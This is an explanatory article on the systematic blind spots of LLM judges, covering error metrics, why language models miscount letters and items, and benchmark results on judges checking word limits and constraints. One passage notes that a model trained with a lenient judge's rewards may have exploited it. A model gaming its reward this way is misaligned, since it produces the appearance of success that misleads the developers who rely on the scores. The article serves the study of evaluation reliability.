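# Known blind spots of LLM judges: counting, checking mathematics and confident false answers

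## How a language model grades answers and how its errors are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades answers, usually those of other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program cannot tell whether an essay or a medical reply is good. They use the verdicts in benchmark scores and release decisions, and as rewards when training new models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe using LLM judges as standard practice.

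LLM judges make some kinds of error systematically, so repeating the same judgment does not average them out. These errors are called blind spots, and an overall accuracy figure is a poor way to find them. For example, judges miscount words and items, mark wrong calculations and flawed proofs as correct, and accept false statements that sound fluent and confident.

### Four ways to set up the grading

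In direct assessment, the simplest set-up, the judge sees a question and one answer to grade (the candidate answer) and returns a score, for instance from 1 to 5. Scores from different judges are hard to compare, because one judge's 3 may be another's 4.

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidate answers instead of scoring each on a scale. The order of the answers can sway the choice, so Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie when the judge picked different winners in the two runs. The result only ranks the two answers, and both may be wrong.

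In a third set-up, the judge also receives a known correct answer, called a reference answer, and decides whether the candidate answer matches it. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told their judges to grade trivia answers this way and reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

The fourth set-up uses a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. The judge can assess the criteria one at a time or all together. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time. However, Pombal and colleagues found that judges working this way were slightly more likely to pass their own output on criteria it had failed.

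### One judgment from prompt to verdict

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests judges on individual criteria, gives the example of a task that asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The candidate answer reads: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The rubric's three criteria are exactly two sentences, no letter "e", and correct grammar with real words.

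A program first builds the prompt by pasting the task, the candidate answer and the numbered criteria into a template. The template's instructions are to treat each criterion separately, use only the text provided and give no credit for style where a criterion fails. The allowed labels are "yes", "partial" and "no". The judge then generates text, sometimes with reasoning before the labels. The program extracts the labels from that text, which must follow a fixed data format in MCJudgeBench.

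To check the second criterion, the judge has to search 13 words, 46 letters in all, for an "e". The first sentence has none. The second has four, in "near", "lone" and "tree", and even one would break the rule, so the right label is "no". The meaning of the sentences doesn't affect the label. This is a hard constraint, a requirement that a short program can check, and here one line of code would get it right every time. The third criterion, grammar, requires reading the answer. The answer reads well and meets two of the three criteria, so a judge that gives one general score could easily miss the failure.

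Errors can also occur when software reads the judge's verdict. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), prompts the judge to end with the word GRADE and the letter C or I, then uses a text pattern to extract the letter, according to UK AISI's *model graded* page. If the pattern finds nothing, Inspect records the answer as unscored and does not prompt the judge again, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. Such failures are rare with strong models but common with weak ones. When Lee and colleagues rearranged their prompt without changing its content, the small model Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5% of its labels. Counting unreadable output as a change raised the figure to 27.6%.

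### Rates for each kind of error

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can err in two directions: it can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Two rates keep these apart. Write TP for correct answers that the judge accepts, FN for correct answers that it rejects, TN for wrong answers that it rejects and FP for wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

- True positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
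- True negative rate: TNR = TN / (TN + FP), the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, illustrates the calculation. Human raters found 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct and 28.0% wrong. The judge accepted most of the correct answers (61.2% of all answers) and rejected the rest (10.8%). It rejected most of the wrong answers (27.1% of all answers) and accepted the rest (0.9%). Its TPR is therefore 61.2 / 72.0, or 85.0%, and its TNR is 27.1 / 28.0, or 96.8%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88.3%. Accuracy alone does not show that the judge rejected about one in seven correct answers but accepted only about one in thirty wrong ones.

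Many papers report F1 instead. F1 is calculated for one class of answers at a time. It combines the share of the class that the judge found with the share of the answers it put in the class that belong there. For correct answers F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and for wrong answers it is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). The legal judge's F1 is 0.91 for correct answers and 0.82 for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes, here 0.87, and it also works with three or more labels. Each label counts equally, however rare it is, so a judge cannot get a high macro-F1 by doing well only on the most common label.

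Macro-F1 is also flawed, because it changes with the mix of correct and wrong answers in the test set. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of TPR and TNR, called balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on that mix. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy (90% against 85%) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and their argument holds for their purpose, which is to compare how often different models break the rule. Someone who has to investigate every alarm might still choose B. It is safer to look at TPR and TNR separately, because balanced accuracy also hides which kind of error a judge makes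 more often. A TPR of 95% with a TNR of 65% gives the same 80% as the reverse.

### Random error and blind spots

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same judge can give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. Taking the majority verdict of several runs can reduce this variation, but it does not always reduce errors. If a judge gets a certain answer wrong with probability p on each run, independently, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore lowers an error probability of 0.3 to 0.22, raises one of 0.7 to 0.78, and leaves one of 1 unchanged, because it moves the result towards the judge's most frequent verdict. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) states more generally that a judge's bias does not shrink as the number of calls grows.

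Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error, but it removed only a small part of the total error in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). Three open models each judged three times whether a summary agreed with its source. Voting raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. For Qwen 3, that was 1.2 points of a 20.6-point shortfall from perfect accuracy. Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the human labels, since each summary had only one, but more voting was not going to remove it. Early experiments with up to ten runs showed no real difference in how far the judges agreed with themselves.

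A judge can score an answer the same way each time and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the small model LLaMA-3-8B had 97.3% exact consistency over three gradings of each answer, but its scores on mathematics had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.03). Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, but its correlation with human ratings on mathematics was 0.51.

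Asking a different model helps less than one might hope, because models share errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) studied models that answer finance questions, not judges, so the result applies to judges only by analogy. They altered each question, for instance by rewording it or reordering the options. For 60% of all wrong answers, the model was highly consistent across the variants, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the identical wrong answer every time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

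Different judges can make the same grading errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, had made with high confidence. The LLM judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Panels can still help. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

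### What accuracy hides in MCJudgeBench

MCJudgeBench, published in May 2026, shows that an accuracy figure can mean little. It contains 141 instructions with 653 criteria in total. Lee and colleagues generated the candidate answers with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because stronger models tend to satisfy nearly every criterion, which leaves few failures for a judge to find. Human annotators labelled 555 criteria "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no". Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

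A program that always answers "yes" gets 555 of the 653 criteria right (85.0%). The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, or about five more criteria. Eight of the eleven runs scored lower than the program.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Criteria whose label changed over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.306 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% |
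| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 85.5% | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 83.6% | 0.569 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 82.2% | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.1% | 0.607 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% |
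| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |

Macro-F1 distinguishes the judges from the program that always answers "yes". The program's F1 is 0.92 on "yes" and zero on the other two labels, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.306. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1, 0.637, although its accuracy is two points below the program's. Reasoning, where the model works through intermediate steps before answering, raised macro-F1 for all four models tested both with and without it, but it also lowered accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

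Judges recognised "yes" well, "no" less well and "partial" worst. Most judges labelled a partly met criterion "yes" more often than "partial", so an answer that only half meets a criterion tends to get full credit.

The last column helps distinguish random errors from blind spots. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning got about 18% of the criteria wrong, but its label changed across five runs on only 3% of the criteria. The two measurements used different randomness settings, so they are only roughly comparable, but most of the model's errors must repeat on every run.

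The benchmark has only 33 partly met criteria, the cases that matter most, so one changed verdict moves a judge's hit rate on that label by three points. A gap of 0.02 in macro-F1 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between judges. All the answers also came from one model. Pan and colleagues used a larger set of 3,486 criteria and found a similar weakness in the difficult cases. They built their hard subset only from criteria on which four other judges had disagreed. On that subset, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55.7%, where random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but this probably overstates its accuracy, because o3 was one of the two models that set the subset's labels.

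### Which way a judge errs

Judges appear too strict in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), whereas MCJudgeBench, also from May 2026, might suggest that they are lenient. *SEQUOR* measures whether assistants keep to a user's constraints over 50-turn conversations, with a judge checking every turn. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues first tested four judges. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each write two answers per pair, one that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. The judges caught 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but confirmed only 84.9% to 91.1% of the answers meant to comply. Rejecting compliant answers pushes a benchmark's reported compliance below the true level.

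Several differences in design could explain the contrast, so the 98% detection rate is weak evidence about accidental violations. A model told to break a rule will probably break it obviously, whereas the failures in MCJudgeBench were accidental. SEQUOR also has no "partial" label, the one judges had the most trouble with. Its labels assume that the writing model, GPT-5.2, did as instructed, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. Where GPT-5.2 didn't follow its instructions, a judge that graded correctly was marked wrong. The constraints also favored the judges, because the team had discarded any on which three models often disagreed, and those three were among the four judges tested.

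Other studies also found both lenient and strict judges, even for the same type of flaw. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of answers too vague to count as correct. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict and rejected some vague answers that human raters accepted. For agents that operate a computer, *OSReward* (2026) found a large group of lenient judges and a small group of strict ones. In two-thirds of all errors in that study, the judge passed an unfinished task as a success.

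Whether a judge errs toward leniency or harshness should be measured rather than assumed, even for newer models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026) compared 60 judge designs with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On one subset of items, some judges, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, made only false acceptances (a leniency rate of 100%), while others, including GPT-5.5, made only false rejections (a rate of 0%). A judge's leniency can also vary between tasks. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on the MT-Bench benchmark and among the harshest on MindEval.

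## Why language models miscount

To apply the rule against the letter "e" in the earlier example, a judge had to check 46 letters, but a language model receives text in pieces larger than single letters. It processes these pieces in parallel without keeping a running count, so its answer is an estimate unless it writes the items out one by one.

### Letters inside tokens

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that gives each frequent letter sequence its own token. This reduces computation because the model has to predict fewer tokens (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, 2025). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and works only with those numbers.

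A token's embedding does not list the token's letters. Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the letter "r", the model must have learned in training that the first piece contains one, the second none and the third two. If it has the wrong count for one piece, the total will be wrong even if it adds correctly.

Zhang, Cao and You measured this effect in GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024). They generated random strings of the letters a and b, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and asked the model how many a's each contained. Spaces, commas or quotation marks between the letters made the tokenizer separate them. The model either answered at once or wrote down its count as it went.

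| How the letters reached the model | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, written count | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, written count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged into tokens of several letters | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Separated by spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Separated by commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter in a token of its own | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

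On the long strings, writing out the count helped a lot when each letter had its own token, but not at all when letters were merged. GPT-4o mini's errors on the long merged strings were all undercounts, which fits the idea that models miss letters inside tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better but had the same weakness, with 51% accuracy on the long strings when letters were merged and 91% when commas separated them.

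By November 2025, leading models could count the r's in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from that month in which small variations still caused errors. Gemini miscounted when given a misspelling with an extra "r" and a distracting parenthesis. The examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how common such errors were.

Tokens are only part of the explanation. In *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on single characters, accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. The token explanation also failed in one experiment on counting whole items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, most of them from 2024, on lists of 3 to 15 items. Random character strings took about four times as many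 tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed the extra tokens.

### One pass without a running tally

Recurrent networks, an older design, can count as a person does, adding one for each item, because they update an internal state after every token. Most current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel through a fixed number of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that a model with N layers can perform at most N operations in sequence. A counter that goes up once per layer therefore cannot go past about N, or some fixed multiple of it.

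A transformer could instead count all the items at once with attention, the operation by which one token gathers information from others. But attention weights add up to 1, so attention computes an average, not a sum. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of writing a sequence out twice, which doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged. A transformer can get around this if it also has information about each token's position, and thus about the length of the text.

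To count the copies of a token, a model can spread its attention evenly over all c copies, so that each gets a weight of 1/c. A later part of the network must then turn 1/c back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.167, but harder for large ones, since 1/20 and 1/21 differ by only 0.0024. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part that does this conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a model of fixed size fails once the text is long enough.

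An easier method of counting works if embeddings have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Each token then gets its own direction, and the model can keep a separate total for each. Real language models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than dimensions in their embeddings, so the embeddings overlap and the totals interfere with one another.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can in principle express a very wide class of counting properties, including highly nonlinear ones. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. Errors grew with sequence length in all four, but much more slowly in the two trained heavily on code, mathematics or logic.

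### Estimates and favourite wrong numbers

Larger and newer models also estimate when they answer immediately. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records about cities in long passages and asked models how many there were. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, each pair having one with written-out reasoning and one without. In passages of only 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

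In the two models examined internally, certain attention heads (the units that weigh different parts of the input) spread their weight over most of the records at once when the model answered. The signals from individual records were noisy, and neighbouring totals became harder to tell apart as the number of records grew.

Such estimates are often wrong in a systematic way rather than scattered randomly around the true count. In one comparison from the experiment by Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten items correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven. It tended to replace odd totals with a nearby even number. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it almost always counted too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. Because these errors recur, a majority vote over one model's repeated answers would probably return the same wrong number.

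When a model answered wrongly, Ait Hou and colleagues could still read the correct count from its internal activity in 85% to 96% of cases, using a simple linear formula. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise traces the failure to how the model turns its internal count into an output. So at least some miscounts happen after the model has gathered the information it needs.

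### What written-out reasoning changes

Language models can make up for the lack of a running tally by writing out their reasoning. In tests by Shan and colleagues, this raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The models listed the records one by one, and before each new entry their attention heads focused on the next record in the passage.

When Qwen3-8B wrote a list before giving a total, the total came from the list rather than the passage. Shan and colleagues let the model finish its list, then erased its internal representation of either the passage or the list. It still gave the right total 97% of the time without the passage, but only 1% of the time without the list.

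A model can still miss or repeat an item at any step of the list. If this happens with probability γ, independently at each step, the model handles all N items correctly with probability (1 − γ)^N. At an error rate of 0.1% per item, a 500-item tally is exactly right about 61% of the time (0.999^500). At 0.01%, it is right about 95% of the time. A 50-item tally is right about 95% of the time even at the 0.1% error rate.

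The same formula explains why small gains in accuracy per step can matter a great deal, a point *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes about long tasks in general. Reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the number of items that a model has an even chance of counting perfectly from about 690 to about 6,900. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models are not equally accurate at every step, they sometimes correct themselves, and an omission and a double count can cancel out. Most wrong tallies at these error rates would be off by only one or two, which hardly matters for a rough estimate but can change the verdict of a judge that checks a word limit.

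The error rate per item also depends on the length of the text. With reasoning, the small model Gemma 4 E4B counted five records correctly in every 1,000-token passage but in only 43% of the 20,000-token passages. Under the formula, 43% corresponds to an error rate of about 15% per record.

Reasoning helps much less when the items are identical. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of one repeated symbol with a delimiter between the copies. They measured the longest string each model could count exactly more often than not. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths beyond each model's limit, and the wrong answers clustered at round numbers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors past its limit.

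Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Their explanation is that a written tally helps only if the model can find its place in the text again. That is easier with a record about Paris than with the 37th of 80 identical symbols, which looks the same as the rest. This also explains why Shan and colleagues found such large gains. Most answers that a judge grades consist of words and list items that differ from one another, so a limit of 50 shouldn't be applied to them directly.

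### Where counting stood in late 2026

The best recent evidence on elementary tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026). This benchmark has 544 prompts on tasks such as counting objects, sorting lists and reading signs, grouped into 136 families of one original prompt and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without search or code.

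The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter because it estimates the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. If a model fails one prompt in one of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, so one wrong answer in 24 cuts the family's score to a third. The top five scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on this measure.

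| Model and reasoning effort | Single try | Every repeat and variant | Same, mathematics and symbols | Same, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 74.3% | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, highest | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
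| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 63.1% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, highest | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, highest | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

These scores don't measure error rates on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target them individually, but it did favour tasks that are hard for language models. People, by contrast, solved 90.8% of the original prompts on a single attempt without tools.

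On text-only families, the top nine models got every repeat and variant right 83% to 97% of the time. On families with images, the range was 64% to 89%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone made up 23%. Of the 303 cases in which a model miscounted on a particular prompt, 173 were near misses, typically off by one. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these labels, and a second model that repeated the labeling found somewhat fewer near misses overall, so the figure is approximate. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), which also tests counting in images, reports that the stronger models were about 95% accurate for one to four objects. Every model it tested undercounted above 50 objects.

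Moving from low to the highest reasoning effort raised the strict score for counting objects in images by only 1.9 points on average, compared with 26.0 points for editing strings and 28.5 for following formatting rules. For text, a judge's reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98.3% to 57.2% on mathematics and symbols at low effort, where it wrote only 14 reasoning tokens on average. Gemini 4 Neon lost less than two points, but it still wrote 787 on average at its "low" setting.

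Roughly half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes solved. Different models tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded all these answers against a reference answer or a rubric. One example rubric in its instructions requires a response of exactly ten words, so the judge may also have had to count. When it took the exam, it got every repeat and variant right only 43.6% of the time, though grading with a reference answer is usually easier than answering. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the judge's rejections, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. They did not audit the answers the judge accepted, so its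 true negative rate and the number of wrong counts it passed are unknown.

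## How judges handle word limits, item counts and score totals

A judge that checks a word limit has to count the words in a text, often while assessing several other criteria. A pilot experiment in 2025 found two judges much worse at applying such rules than at judging style. A larger benchmark in 2026 found the reverse, but the two tests differ so much in design that the change can't be due entirely to better judges.

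### The VerIF pilot

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, studied what should supply the reward when developers train a model to follow instructions. They compared automatically generated code with two open models as judges: QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't. Each test item had an instruction and two answers, one that met every constraint and another that broke at least one. Each method had to pick the better answer.

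| Method | Worse answer broke only hard constraints | Worse answer broke only soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The hard constraints covered length, format and keywords, while the soft ones covered style and content. Code was about twice as accurate as the better judge on hard constraints but far less accurate than either judge on soft ones. QwQ-32B was particularly poor at judging length and keywords, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models' general weakness at counting.

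*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of 444 instructions, each paired with one answer that meets all its constraints and one that does not. GPT-4o wrote three to five constraints for each instruction and worked them into one or two sentences. It then wrote eight answers per instruction, from which the team chose the two. In 264 pairs, the worse answer breaks a single constraint. GPT-4o as a judge chose correctly in only 54.4% of these pairs, compared with 85.1% of those with three or more violations. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored 60.4% when it graded the answers itself and 75.5% when it wrote code to check the hard constraints, in both cases combined with the score of a separate reward model.

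The research institute Ai2 has a different benchmark that is also called IFBench. It measures how well models follow instructions, not how well they judge. Its scores, such as 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, therefore can't be compared with the figures in the table.

### Scores below a coin toss

Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, yet both judges scored far below that on hard constraints, almost certainly because the pilot counted ties as errors. *VERIF* does not say whether it did, but code's score of 13.2% on soft constraints is strong evidence that it did. Code checked only the hard constraints, and both answers in those pairs met them, so it must have given both the same score nearly every time. If each tie had earned half a point, code would have scored about 50%.

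Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer separately. It gets a pair right only if it accepts the good answer and rejects the bad one. If the two verdicts are independent, the probability of getting a pair right is the true positive rate times the true negative rate (TPR × TNR). A judge that flips a coin for each answer gets 25% of the pairs right, and one that passes everything gets none.

A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 35% would score 0.90 × 0.35 = 31.5%, the same as QwQ-32B on hard constraints. It would tie on 62% of the pairs and prefer the worse answer in only 6.5%. If each tie earned half a point, it would score 62.5%, which is its balanced accuracy. Other combinations of TPR and TNR also give 31.5%, so these rates are not estimates for QwQ-32B. But the example shows that a judge can score this low by overlooking most violations, without tending to prefer answers that break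 the rules.

A later retest supports this reading. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave the same two models the pairs from the pilot's benchmark but had them compare the answers side by side, which should leave fewer ties. Over all pairs, QwQ-32B scored 63.7%, up from 37.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.2%, up from 28.6%. These scores are still poor, but much of the original shortfall came from the scoring method.

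The judge's errors also did less damage in training than one might expect from the pilot. Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that started at 68.4% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. The model reached 84.5% when code graded the hard constraints and QwQ-32B graded the soft ones, and 81.7% when QwQ-32B graded both. However, rewards rose faster when QwQ-32B graded both, and the team suspects that the judge was easier to exploit.

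### One text counted at 79 and at 120 words

The pilot gives only hit rates, but an example from June 2026 shows the counts themselves. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) sets up a contest in which language models write paragraphs with open slots. Filling a paragraph's slots with different sets of words should produce true descriptions of unrelated fields. The models then grade one another against a reference submission that scores 7 on every criterion, including "impressive length".

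Five judges graded a paragraph by Gemini 2.5 Flash on how to distribute scarce resources, and their word counts ranged from 79 to 120. Claude Opus 4.5 put it at about 120 words, called it comparable to the reference and rated it 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 79 words, called it noticeably shorter and rated it 4. Nordfors describes the two verdicts as opposite, which is true of the comments, but both ratings are below the reference's 7.

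With its slots filled in for ecosystems, the paragraph has 88 words, so the unfilled version must be about as long. Claude Opus 4.5's count was therefore more than a third too high, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about a tenth too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro also counted 108 words in a reference paragraph that has 120. Because both of its counts were about a tenth too low, they still gave the correct ratio, with the graded paragraph 73% as long as the reference paragraph. This kind of error cancels out when a judge compares two texts, but not when it checks a text against a fixed limit.

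This is a single example, chosen to make a point. The conditions were bad for counting because the judges ran without reasoning or tools and were prompted to rate length, not count words. But many rubrics require judges to assess length this way, and readers can mistake a guess for a measurement when the judge's explanation includes a precise figure.

The same submission contained six paragraphs where the rules asked for five. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly mentioned "six archetypes" in its comment but did not object. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out the extra paragraph. So a judge can count correctly and still fail to check the count against the required number.

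Wen and colleagues found a more consistent form of this error. In one of their examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which take priority) asks for exactly three bullet points, and the user asks for five. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini counted the bullets correctly but preferred the answer with five. The example comes from a source where such conflicts are common, and most judges did worse than chance at ranking answers to its instructions.

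### Numerical rules in IF-RewardBench

IF-RewardBench, from March 2026, has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. To determine whether each answer met each constraint, Wen and colleagues used existing checking scripts where available and otherwise had two people judge. They tested 22 judges. The 14 that were general language models received a checklist and gave a verdict on every constraint.

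The judges generally did better on numerical constraints (the number of words, sentences, paragraphs or solutions) and format than on style and situation (such as staying in a role), where they also trailed the human annotators most. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the correct labels, even when one label is much more common than the other.

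Across all constraint types, every judge in the table below was better at recognising compliance than violations. The ranking column shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge's scores put the answers in the same order as the correct labels and about 0 if the order is random.

| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint broken | Ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
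| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

Part of the gap between the two F1 columns comes from the mix of labels, because the answers met 74.6% of the constraints. With that mix, a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 90% would have an F1 of about 0.93 for met constraints and 0.82 for broken ones. The human annotators have a gap too, so comparing the judges with them is fairer, and it still shows a weakness at detecting violations. GPT-5.1's F1 is 0.04 below the annotators' on met constraints but 0.13 below on broken ones. Qwen2.5-72B's is 0.08 below on met constraints and 0.49 below on broken ones.

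### Stronger models, reasoning or a different test

The source of the labels probably explains much of the reversal between hard and soft constraints. GPT-4o wrote the constraints and the answers in the pilot's benchmark, and Wen and colleagues list it as the annotator too. If it did label the answers, a judge could do well on style there by favouring the same answers as GPT-4o, whereas in IF-RewardBench it had to match human labels. GPT-4o may also have miscounted when it labelled the length constraints, so that code that counted correctly was marked wrong. This could be one reason code reached only 60.6%.

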